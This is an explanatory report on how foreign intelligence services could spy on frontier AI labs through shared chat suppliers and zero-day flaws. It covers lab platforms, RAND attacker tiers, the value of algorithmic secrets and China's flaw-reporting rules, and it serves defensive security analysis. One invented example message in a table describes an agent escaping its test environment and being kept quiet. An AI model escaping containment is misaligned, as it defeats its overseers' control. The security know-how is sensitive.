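# Espionage against frontier AI labs through workplace chat platforms and zero-day exploits

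## The labs, their secrets and the software they talk on

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Their staff discuss research, plans and problems on a chat platform, workplace software for messages, channels, files and search. The best-known examples are Slack and Microsoft Teams. Most of the big American labs rent this software from an outside supplier, so a foreign intelligence service that wants to follow a lab's work can target the supplier as well as the lab.

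The worry is that an intelligence service could break into one supplier and read several labs' messages. Suppose it finds a flaw in the platform that the supplier does not know about. If three or four labs keep their workspaces there (a workspace is one customer's separate area on the platform), the service could read what researchers at each lab wrote that morning and compare the labs' results, even if nobody at the labs had made a mistake. This scenario requires several labs to share a supplier, and the public record largely supports that they do. It also requires a single flaw to open more than one workspace, which depends on the flaw and on how the supplier built the platform.

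### What a chat platform stores and who can read it

Slack and Teams are hosted services, meaning the supplier runs the software on its own servers for many customers at once. The app on an employee's laptop fetches messages from those servers. Some organisations run their own chat servers instead, as the French state does with Tchap, a messenger with more than 600,000 users. According to The Next Web's *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack*, the German armed forces and Swiss Post use the same underlying technology, and these buyers chose it to control the server.

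Most of a workspace's content is in channels, which are ongoing conversations open either to the whole company or to invited members. Direct messages are between two people or a small group. Both can include files such as documents, screenshots, charts and spreadsheets. The platform also keeps a search index, a record of which words occur in which messages, so searching for a project name brings up a two-year-old thread in about a second. Employees rely on this to find forgotten decisions, and an intruder with an employee's access can run the same searches.

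Software writes much of the text in a workspace. Connected apps are third-party programs or AI assistants with permission to read or write there, and each typically holds an access token, a digital pass that lets it in without anyone re-entering a password. Infobae's *Meta se pasa a Slack para impulsar el uso de agentes* (2026) describes how software teams link Slack to the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, the task tracker Jira and the build tool Jenkins. These programs automatically post notices of new code, reviews of changes and failures in a project's channel, which becomes a running log of the technical work.

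AI assistants need wider access than a program that only posts alerts. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, works inside shared channels. Administrators choose the channels and connect the assistant to tools, data and codebases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Tag embeds Anthropic's AI in Slack*. Todorova (2026) writes in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* that it can follow conversations and use its memory and standing instructions to decide when to join in. Such an assistant also shares messages with another company. When a user asks Claude a question in Slack, Anthropic receives the question and related messages that the user can see, according to Anthropic's *Claude and Slack, better together*.

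A user can read the channels open to them and their own direct messages, and an app acting on their behalf should have the same limits. The customer's administrators have wider access. They decide who belongs to which channel and how long messages are kept, and depending on the plan and settings, they can export private conversations for a lawsuit or an internal investigation, which is called eDiscovery. Robin Larson, Anthropic's first IT hire, recalls in *Scaling Smarter*, a Slack marketing page about Anthropic as a customer, that putting Claude into Slack made the company think hard about administrator controls, eDiscovery and compartmentation. Compartmentation means restricting each piece of information to the people whose work requires it.

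The supplier can technically read nearly everything. Encryption on the line and on the disks protects messages from a wiretapper or someone who steals a hard drive, but a server has to handle messages in readable form to index and summarise them. Slack sells such features, and Anthropic's *How Slack, a Salesforce company, unlocks organizational knowledge with Claude* describes Slack's use of Anthropic's model for summaries and recaps. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants' devices read a message, would prevent the supplier from reading messages but would also rule out the usual server-side search and summaries. Contracts and internal rules restrict what the supplier's staff may look at, but they don't restrain an attacker who has taken over the supplier's servers.

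### Which labs use which platform

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use Slack. Former OpenAI employees told The Information that everyone at the company, then 3,000 people, used Slack constantly to discuss their work. An engineer who left in 2025 wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that everything ran on Slack, that he received perhaps ten emails in his whole time there, and that the top executives regularly joined in the channels. He also mentions "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions" and says that the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. An intruder in one OpenAI workspace would therefore not necessarily see the others.

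Anthropic's own managers describe its use of Slack in the supplier's advertising. Slack's page lists the research, engineering, product, sales and customer success teams among the users. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's Head of Americas, called Slack the company's "central nervous system" and its "source of truth" in an interview that Salesforce, Slack's owner, recorded at its 2025 conference. Anthropic then had 1,600 staff and, as she put it, "a thousand different channels". Such advertising is decent evidence of who the customers are, though poor evidence of how much money the product saves. Todorova's account of August 2026, in which Anthropic teams analyse data and trace bugs in shared channels, is consistent with the advertising.

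xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also uses Slack, according to press reports. During layoffs in September 2025, membership of its internal Slack fell from more than 1,500 to around 900 within days, by a tally that Business Insider saw. Most xAI employees were then data annotators, who label and correct training material, so the tally reveals little about where the researchers talked. *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* gives better evidence, describing a Slack channel belonging to the team that trains Grok in February 2026, on the day staff learned that SpaceX would acquire the company. Some of the most sensitive talk may happen elsewhere. Elon Musk has run a huge group chat for the AI staff, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) describes such a chat with hundreds of engineers, where Musk reportedly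 shared data showing that the company trailed its competitors. Neither account identifies the chat software.

Meta is the newest and least settled case. For about ten years it built and used its own chat tool, Workchat. CzechCrunch's *Chybné rozhodnutí, které ovlivní 70 tisíc zaměstnanců* reports that Meta then moved to Google Chat and within a year decided to move some 70,000 employees to Slack during September 2026. The source for the decision is a memo from Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, which Business Insider and The Information both say they have seen. Meta has made no official announcement and declined to comment, and no public report confirms that the move is complete. In Gazetteer SF's *Meta’s internal solution to its AI needs*, a Meta employee says that Google Chat had become the main internal chat service, which put Meta's conversations on the servers of a direct rival.

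Wang's stated reason for the switch is that Slack is "the strongest platform available today for agents", meaning AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and he points to the number of outside tools that already plug into it. These connected apps draw labs to the same supplier, but they also widen access to a workspace.

It is unclear which chat product Google DeepMind uses. WIRED reports a letter in which DeepMind employees accuse Google of shutting down or reconfiguring internal chat venues during a dispute over unionisation, but does not name the product. Google sells its own chat product, so DeepMind presumably uses that, though this is a guess. If it does, a break-in at Slack would not expose DeepMind's internal conversations.

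Several leading labs, though not all, therefore use the same supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic use Slack, xAI very probably does, and Meta does too if its migration went as planned. These accounts don't show what each lab keeps off Slack or which protective settings it has bought. The evidence on OpenAI dates from 2025 and may be out of date, since companies can switch quickly; Meta changed platforms twice in little more than a year.

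Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, runs on Anthropic's technology, as The Information noted when Claude Tag launched as a competitor to Slackbot. If a rival lab turns on Slack's AI features, Anthropic's model may therefore process its messages. Whether Anthropic receives that text depends on where Slack runs the model and on what terms. There is no public account of whether OpenAI, xAI or Meta use these features internally.

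### Weights, secrets and zero-days

A foreign intelligence service would most want two kinds of property from a lab. The first is model weights, the file of numbers that is a trained AI model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) explains that weights are attractive to steal because producing them takes data, research and enormous computing power, while using a stolen copy takes only the hardware to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the file. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so nobody posts them in a chat channel, and defenders have a chance to notice a transfer of that size.

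Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, such as which change to the method worked, which mix of data helped, or which promising idea failed. They can often be stated in a few sentences. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, Dean (2025) tries to quantify how well a lab protects them. He imagines ranking everything the lab has learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top ten kilobytes of plain text. By his standard, the lab has protected its secrets if an attacker gets no more than one kilobyte of that text, roughly 170 English words or one longish chat message.

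For comparison, Dean assumes that a thief would have to move about two terabytes in a month to steal the weights. He describes the gap as about a millionfold, but by his own figures it is two billionfold. Either way, limits on outgoing traffic that might catch someone stealing weights would be unlikely to detect a stolen secret. Dean concludes that secrets are significantly harder to defend than weights, partly because around a thousand employees at a leading lab have broad access to them and could probably write them down from memory. He adds that attackers might also take secrets through messaging platforms such as Slack, without an insider's help. Dean chose his thresholds as definitions for a forecast, and nobody has measured how much of a lab's advantage would fit into a kilobyte, but a file of terabytes is far larger than a paragraph of text whatever the thresholds.

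A zero-day is a software flaw that the supplier does not know about and has therefore had zero days to fix. A zero-day exploit is a working way to use the flaw. Installing updates promptly is a customer's best defence against known flaws, but no update exists for a zero-day. With a hosted service, only the supplier can repair the server anyway.

### How strong an attacker, how strong a defence

Discussions of lab security often use terms from RAND's study, which sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The study also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the class with the same number. The table lists both scales, with the budgets and team sizes as Dean restates them.

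| Attacker | Typical case | Budget | Duration | Team | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | up to $1,000 | days | not stated | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on low-priority targets | up to $10,000 | weeks | one person or a group | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million | months | about 10 | SL3 |
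| OC4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | up to $10 million | a year | about 100 | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. OC4 operations are common, with more than a hundred a year worldwide according to Dean's table, but RAND describes OC5 operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

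The budgets can mislead readers who estimate a state's costs from the market price of an exploit, which RAND warns against. In RAND's example, a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has a stock of such exploits, and staff to find more, pays far less for each additional use.

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding individual zero-days, having direct access to zero-days at scale, and going through "vendors with access to information", a description that fits a chat supplier. RAND asked experts how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about states. Access to zero-days at scale was among the points that divided them most, so their ratings are least certain for the kind of attack considered here.

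A larger difficulty is that RAND's report is about protecting model weights, not conversations. RAND treats source code, training data and model architecture as important but outside the report's scope. It explains that architecture is harder to protect because the information is small, many people need it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". All three reasons also apply to chat messages. Some of RAND's strongest measures, such as interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them, have no obvious counterpart for chat, because people must read a discussion to take part in it.

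A lab could in principle guard its weights to SL4 while its researchers discuss the training method in a workspace that an OC3 group could enter. Dean therefore rates the security of weights and secrets separately. On either rating, a lab reaches a level only if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding the matching attacker. When a lab or regulator cites a security level, readers can learn little about the chat platform's security unless they know whether the level covers weights or secrets.

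## What a foreign service would learn from a lab's chat

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) gives the best first-hand description of what accumulates in a lab's chat. It says that Slack, Google Docs and the note-taking service Notion contain details of OpenAI's launches and reliability incidents, its internal codenames and the exact definitions of its key measures. The list leans towards business matters because it comes from a description of a tool that answers employees' questions about company data. Research channels would add a good deal to it. The table gives the main kinds of material, with invented messages as examples.

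| Material | Invented example | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Results of experiments, including failures | "The new data filter did nothing at the larger size" | Copy what worked and skip what didn't |
| Status of training runs | "Unstable again overnight, restarting from Tuesday's copy" | Estimate when the next model will be ready and what is delaying it |
| Release plans | "Launch moves to the 14th unless testing slips" | Time its own launch |
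| Computing capacity | "We lose 2,000 chips to the product team on Monday" | Judge how large a model the lab can train |
| Safety incidents | "The agent got out of its test environment, keep this thread small" | Learn a model's weaknesses, or embarrass the lab |
| Who works on what | "Ask Priya, nobody else understands the scheduler" | Choose whom to recruit, deceive or pressure |
| Credentials and links | "Temporary login for the dashboard is below" | Get into other systems |

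A lab's failed experiments may be worth as much to a rival as its successes. Researchers mostly publish what worked, but a lab's chat channels also show what a team tried for six weeks and then dropped. A rival that reads this saves the six weeks and the computing time.

An intruder who finds a working password or access token in a thread can enter a system rather than just read about it. How often lab staff post credentials is not publicly known. Links are surely common, and even a link the intruder cannot open may reveal the name of a project or the address of an internal system.

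### Why the picture would be accurate

Employees write in chat to get work done, and their colleagues would notice factual errors. Press releases and technical papers have a different purpose, and lawyers and marketing staff may have edited them. Chat is also current, so an intelligence service can learn from this morning's messages that a training run failed, without waiting for a product launch. It can also search years of older threads for the background.

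The service can also check one channel against another. If a researcher complains about a shortage of chips, the data centre team's channel will probably show whether the shortage is real. Automatic notices from connected apps provide a third, timestamped record. A service with access to several labs can also compare them. If three labs separately abandon a method, it probably doesn't work, whereas a single lab might have abandoned it because of a local bug.

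Xu and colleagues describe an OpenAI employee who asked the data tool why use of a product feature had dipped in December. The tool answered that a logging fault, which began on 13 November 2025, had led the company to undercount. Someone who had stolen only the usage figures would have lacked this context and concluded that the feature was losing users.

The service would still miss some of the most sensitive conversations, which happen in person or in a restricted workspace, and the messages it read would include jokes, exaggeration and rumours. Although the lab would still lose its secrets, an accurate view of its progress might make a rival government less prone to panic.

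### What the Nvidia leak revealed

An intruder read internal discussions at OpenAI in 2023, but the text never became public. The best public sample of an AI team's chat comes from the chip company Nvidia. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping 'A Human Lifetime' of Videos Per Day* (August 2024) drew on Slack messages, emails and documents about Cosmos, the internal name of an unreleased model that the company was training on video. The leak came mainly from one Slack channel, according to Willison (2024), a programmer who commented on the story when it appeared.

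A competitor would have learned a lot about the training data. On Slack, someone recommended films as a source of "gaming-like 3D consistency" at much higher quality than game footage. An emailed project update said the next week's collection would focus on cinematic, drone and first-person footage to bring the data closer to a target mix, a typical algorithmic secret.

The leak also showed how far the project had got. In a May email quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA caught scraping 'human lifetime' of YouTube videos per day*, Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of research, wrote that the team was finalising the first version of its data pipeline and securing computing resources. A rival reading this in May could have guessed that full-scale training was still some way off. Slack messages described the downloading operation. Notebookcheck reports that it used 20 to 30 rented virtual machines, and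 TechSpot puts its scale at 80 years of video a day. Notebookcheck also lists the products that Cosmos was meant to support, including Nvidia's robotics project and autonomous vehicle software.

A lab's chat can also reveal its legal risks. Nvidia employees had asked whether they could use YouTube videos and datasets that academics had compiled for research. Liu answered one of them in Slack, "This is an executive decision", and said the team had approval for all of the data. Nvidia told 404 Media that it complied fully with "the letter and the spirit of copyright law". Soon after 404 Media published its story, a YouTube creator filed a class action against Nvidia, the outlet reported. A foreign service holding such messages could keep them to pressure the company, or pass them to a journalist when it chose.

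The leak has weaknesses as evidence about frontier labs. The published passages contain little about the model's design or experimental results, but journalists chose them for their legal interest, so they can't show how much technical detail the channel held. Two of the most useful items, the target mix and the state of the pipeline, came from emails, so an intruder with access only to Slack might have missed both.

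### How little text a thief needs

By the measure that Dean devised for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a lab fails if one kilobyte of the month's most useful ten leaks, whether as code or as plain language. A thief would rarely know in advance which kilobyte to take, so it is more realistic to imagine one who copies everything and sorts it later. A rough calculation gives the size of such a haul. Assume that:

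- the lab has 3,000 staff, the figure for OpenAI in The Information's account
- each of them sends 50 messages per working day
- an average message takes 200 bytes, or about 35 words
- a month has 22 working days

Only the staff figure has a source, and the rest are guesses. Multiplying them gives 3.3 million messages and 660 MB of text a month, about 1/3,000 the size of a 2 TB file of weights. Even if the guesses are well off, the text would still be much smaller than the weights. Xu and colleagues count more than 3,500 internal users of OpenAI's data platform, and VentureBeat gives a figure of 4,000 employees for the tool built on it. If 4,000 people each wrote three times as much as assumed, the month's text would come to 2.6 GB, less than 1/700 the size of the weights. Attached files would add a lot of data, but a thief wouldn't need to take most of them.

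The month's 660 MB of chat averages 30 MB per working day, about as much as ten phone photographs. Even a copy of the whole month's chat would fall below traffic limits meant to protect weights, and a limit low enough to catch it would also stop ordinary work. If the thief copies the messages from the supplier's servers, they never cross the lab's network, so the lab's monitoring can't detect the transfer. The supplier might see it, but one customer's text is a small part of the supplier's total traffic.

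On the same assumptions, Dean's ten kilobytes are 50 messages out of 3.3 million, and the lab fails his test if an attacker gets the right five. The measure is crude because it counts bytes, not meaning. "It worked" is nine bytes long and could be the most valuable message of the month to someone who has read the rest of the thread. Some of the ten kilobytes may also be in code or documents and never appear in chat.

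The sheer number of irrelevant messages used to give chat some protection. Most of those 3.3 million messages would be about meetings, broken laptops and lunch, and an intelligence service would have needed many analysts who understood machine learning to find the fifty that mattered. Language models now do much of this work cheaply. A token, the word fragment by which providers charge, averages about four bytes in English, so the month's text comes to about 165 million tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a model could read all of it once for about $165. Even ten times that would be within the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 attacker. A state would probably run a downloaded model on its own machines to avoid sending stolen text to a commercial provider.

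OpenAI's data tool shows that this kind of sifting works on a lab's own material. The tool turns messages and documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings even when the words differ. It then gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The tool checks what each employee has permission to see, but those checks wouldn't restrict a thief with a copy of the text. It also keeps notes on corrections and earlier findings. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the tool was still working on a question about user numbers after more than 22 minutes without such notes, but spent less than a minute and a half on the same question with them. A foreign service that followed a lab for a year could build up similar notes.

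A foreign service reading a lab's stolen chat would still make mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that without enough context, even strong models can get user counts badly wrong or misinterpret internal terms. They found that a table's meaning often lay in the code that produced it. Their tool can read that code, which a thief with only the chat would not have. Even OpenAI's staff complained of spending a lot of time telling similar tables apart.

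### What algorithmic secrets are worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and didn't explain the figure. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives an argument that others can check. It claims that stealing the labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster of chips ten or more times larger.

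He estimates that better algorithms improve how efficiently labs use computing power by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. He also expects American labs to be years ahead if they can keep their secrets. The gains multiply, so if *g* is the yearly improvement and *t* is the lead in years, the secrets are worth a factor of *g* to the power *t* in computing power. At 3.2 times a year, a two-year lead is worth a factor of 10 and a four-year lead a factor of 100.

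Most later estimates of *g* are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study, and Amodei said four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. It finds a fall of about ninefold, with a very wide range, for the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the falling price of running models at a fixed score, and gets about 2.5 times. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to these numbers.

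| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Lead needed for a factor of 10 | Worth of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 3.2x | 2.0 years | 1.8x |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2x to 6x | 1.3 to 3.3 years | 1.4x to 2.4x |
| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | 4x | 1.7 years | 2.0x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6x | 1.3 years | 2.4x |
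| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9x (3x to 40x) | 1.0 year (0.6 to 2.1) | 3.0x (1.7x to 6.3x) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) | 2.5 years (1.1 to 5.5) | 1.6x (1.2x to 2.7x) |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the rate of progress therefore holds up reasonably well, and his conclusion depends mainly on the length of the lead. Dean, writing a year after him, put the Chinese frontier about six months behind. By the central estimates, the secrets would then give an advantage of a factor of 1.6 to 3, well short of ten. Even that may be too high, because if Chinese labs are six months behind in performance while using fewer chips, their algorithms may be less than six months behind, or not behind at all. Amodei said in the same interview that the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American labs.

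Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the secrets have already leaked. In 2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within one to two years unless security improved, and he said theft was probably China's most likely way of staying competitive. A short lead is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with Chinese researchers finding the same methods themselves or reading them in published papers.

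A more direct test is to compare how much performance different developers get from the same computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own efficiency. Developers differed in efficiency, by up to 61-fold among smaller models. But among the best-performing models, 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance came from computing power.

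Their coefficients also imply that OpenAI is about 4.6 times as efficient as China's DeepSeek and about 1.5 times as efficient as Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. These ratios are very uncertain because the standard error on OpenAI's coefficient is nearly as large as the coefficient. The true advantage over DeepSeek could be nothing or well over tenfold. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of computing power for many proprietary models. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many of the labs' newer secrets probably concern those models.

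Averages may also obscure the secrets that matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Researchers published both advances, so anyone could use them. If a lab made a discovery of that size today and kept it secret, a short description could give a rival several years' worth of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks such breakthroughs may matter more than the steady yearly gains. The most useful ten kilobytes from a month without a breakthrough would be worth far less.

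A theft could thus be worth a factor of ten if the lab is a year or more ahead, or holds one very large discovery, but a factor of two or three is a better guess for a lead of several months. Aschenbrenner reckons that American export controls on chips make computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so a theft worth a factor of three would cancel out their effect. A service with continuing access to a lab's chat would stay within days of what the lab writes down without having to repeat the theft. That access is more valuable the faster the lab would otherwise pull ahead.

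These secrets could also become more valuable as labs hand more of their research to AI systems. In Tadepalli's model, making AI cheaper to run has the same effect as hiring more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. A secret that halves the running cost would double the thief's automated research staff and make its products cheaper. Tadepalli stresses that estimates of the efficiency trend differ by an order of magnitude, and his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

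### What the thief would still lack

Stealing a lab's secrets would not give a rival the lab's chips. Amodei argues for export controls on the grounds that a developer with more chips will still get a better model, however efficient algorithms become. Suppose a lab has ten times as many chips as its rival and algorithms three times as efficient, which together give it a thirtyfold advantage. If the rival steals every secret, the lab still has a tenfold advantage. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the computing power used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, which alone could explain the entire improvement in the top score.

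Some secrets are also worth less to a developer with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated a decade's progress at a factor of 22,000, but in very small training runs, all the innovations the paper tested gave a combined factor of only about eight. A rival limited to small runs might apply a large lab's method correctly and see little benefit.

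The thief also wouldn't have the model's weights, so it would have to train its own model from what it had read. But some of what a lab knows is never written down. An engineer may know from experience which warning to ignore, or when a run that looks unhealthy will recover. Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models even after allowing for release date and developer. Specialisation may explain part of this spread, since some models are built for tasks the test doesn't measure, but it suggests that even a company with full access to its own methods can't reliably repeat its best result.

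A rival can get unwritten knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, and someone reading the lab's chat channels could probably work out who they are.

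## How one unknown flaw can open many organisations at once

The damage from a zero-day in a chat platform depends largely on where the flaw is. It may be in the supplier's servers, in the app on an employee's laptop or phone, or in the lab's own server if the lab runs its own chat software.

| Location of the flaw | What one attack opens | Who fixes it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Possibly every workspace on the platform | The supplier, for all customers at once | Mainly the supplier |
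| App on a laptop or phone | One device and whatever its owner can read | The supplier writes an update and each user or IT department installs it | The lab, if it monitors its devices |
| Software the customer runs | One organisation's server, though attackers can repeat the attack elsewhere | The supplier writes an update and each customer installs it | The organisation running the server |

A flaw on the supplier's servers might expose a single file if it is in a minor feature, or open every workspace if it is in the sign-in system, which controls who can read what across the whole platform.

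A foreign service that exploits a flaw in the chat app has to choose its targets and break into their devices one at a time, and each break-in gives the lab another chance to notice. The same is true of flaws in a laptop's or phone's operating system. These flaws can let an intruder read any chat app on the device, so changing chat supplier doesn't protect a lab against them.

### From discovery to fix

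A programmer creates the flaw by mistake, and it may stay in the code for years before anyone finds it. The finder can report it to the supplier, who can then fix it, or can write and test an exploit to use in attacks or sell. The exploit keeps working until a victim notices an attack, someone else reports the flaw, or the supplier unknowingly removes it while rewriting the code. After the supplier publishes a fix, customers who run the software themselves still have to install it, and attackers look for those who haven't.

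It is hard to measure how long such a flaw stays secret, because people who hold them rarely talk about them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare access to a private group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still publicly unknown when the data ended. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The median time to write an exploit was 22 days.

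Ablon and Bogart also measured how often outsiders found and published the same flaws. In a typical year this happened to 5.7 percent of the stock, so an intelligence service holding ten such flaws would lose about one every two years. Over the full 14 years the figure was 40 percent. Exploits the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

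Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small, may be unusual, and covers only public rediscovery. If a second intelligence service had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the records wouldn't show it.

The figures may also be a poor guide to hosted services. A supplier's routine rewrite can remove a flaw for every customer at once. Outsiders can't test their own copy of the server, which makes flaws harder to find. But that also means fewer well-meaning researchers can find and report them, so a flaw in a neglected part of the server could last a long time.

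*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) estimated how long attackers could use a zero-day before the public learned of it. The study searched antivirus records for malicious files that had been on computers before anyone disclosed the flaws they exploited. A typical attack lasted 312 days. Of the 18 flaws in the study, 11 had not previously been known as zero-days, so defenders had missed most of these attacks even after the flaws were disclosed. The method works only if the attacker leaves a file on a machine with antivirus software, so it would probably miss a break-in at a chat supplier.

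### How many zero-days attackers use now

Google publishes an annual count of zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, reports 90 for 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen since 2021. The count includes any flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a fix was public, even if the supplier already knew about it.

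| Zero-days in use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| In business software and equipment | not stated | 36 | 43 |
| Used by Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Used by criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google could name a likely user for only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025. It attributed 18 of those 42 to companies that sell spyware to governments, or to those companies' customers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The year 2025 was the first in which Google attributed more zero-days to such companies than to states' own espionage groups. A government without skilled hackers can therefore buy access to a lab employee's phone.

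Among states, Chinese groups used the most zero-days. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in security products and equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls and routers. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops. An intruder who got into a lab through one of them might still read its chat through an employee's computer.

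The count includes only flaws that someone detected and disclosed, and all 90 now have fixes. It is probably least complete for hosted services. Cloud suppliers don't always publish flaws they fix on their own servers when customers don't have to do anything, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major incidents. A lab therefore can't use the annual count to judge how often attackers break into chat suppliers' servers. A low count for a particular chat platform might mean that the platform is secure, or only that its supplier publishes few of the flaws it finds.

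Some intruders also steal material that can help them find more flaws. In a 2025 campaign using malware called BRICKSTORM, spies linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that the thieves could search this material for new flaws and use them against the companies' customers. If a foreign intelligence service copied a chat supplier's source code, it could study the server software in detail, which outsiders normally can't do.

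### China's 48-hour rule

A state can find flaws itself, buy them, or require companies to report them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes regulations that three Chinese agencies published in July 2021 and that took effect that September. Companies doing business in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Few suppliers can write and test a fix that quickly, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw before it is fixed.

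The duty to report flaws seems to extend to other companies' products. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud in 2021 because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba doesn't own. The rule is weaker for individual researchers. HackerOne's summary, *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describes it as "encouraging" organisations and individuals to report. But researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and the owner must then report it within two days.

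The regulations don't mention handing flaws to hackers, but the ministry shares reports with China's national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. That database's partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a contractor with ties to the Chinese military. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to US companies having to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and the CIA and NSA then becoming partners in CISA's database.

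The Ministry of State Security also gets flaws more directly. Cary and Del Rosso found 151 security companies that supply them to a database the ministry runs. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers on this work and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The total is far higher than the ten or so zero-days a year that Google attributes to Chinese groups, but many of the flaws are presumably minor, duplicated or already public, and Google can count only the attacks that someone detects.

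There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports, but less evidence of how often it uses them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend, and Google's later figures of 12, 5 and 10 don't show a steady rise.

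If a lab's chat supplier does business in China, the supplier may have to report flaws in its product to the Chinese government before it can fix them. Even if it doesn't, its servers probably contain common components that Chinese companies also use and must report on. Other governments also keep flaws for their own use, but China is unusual in requiring companies to report them.

### AI on both sides

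In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the tool's supplier and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

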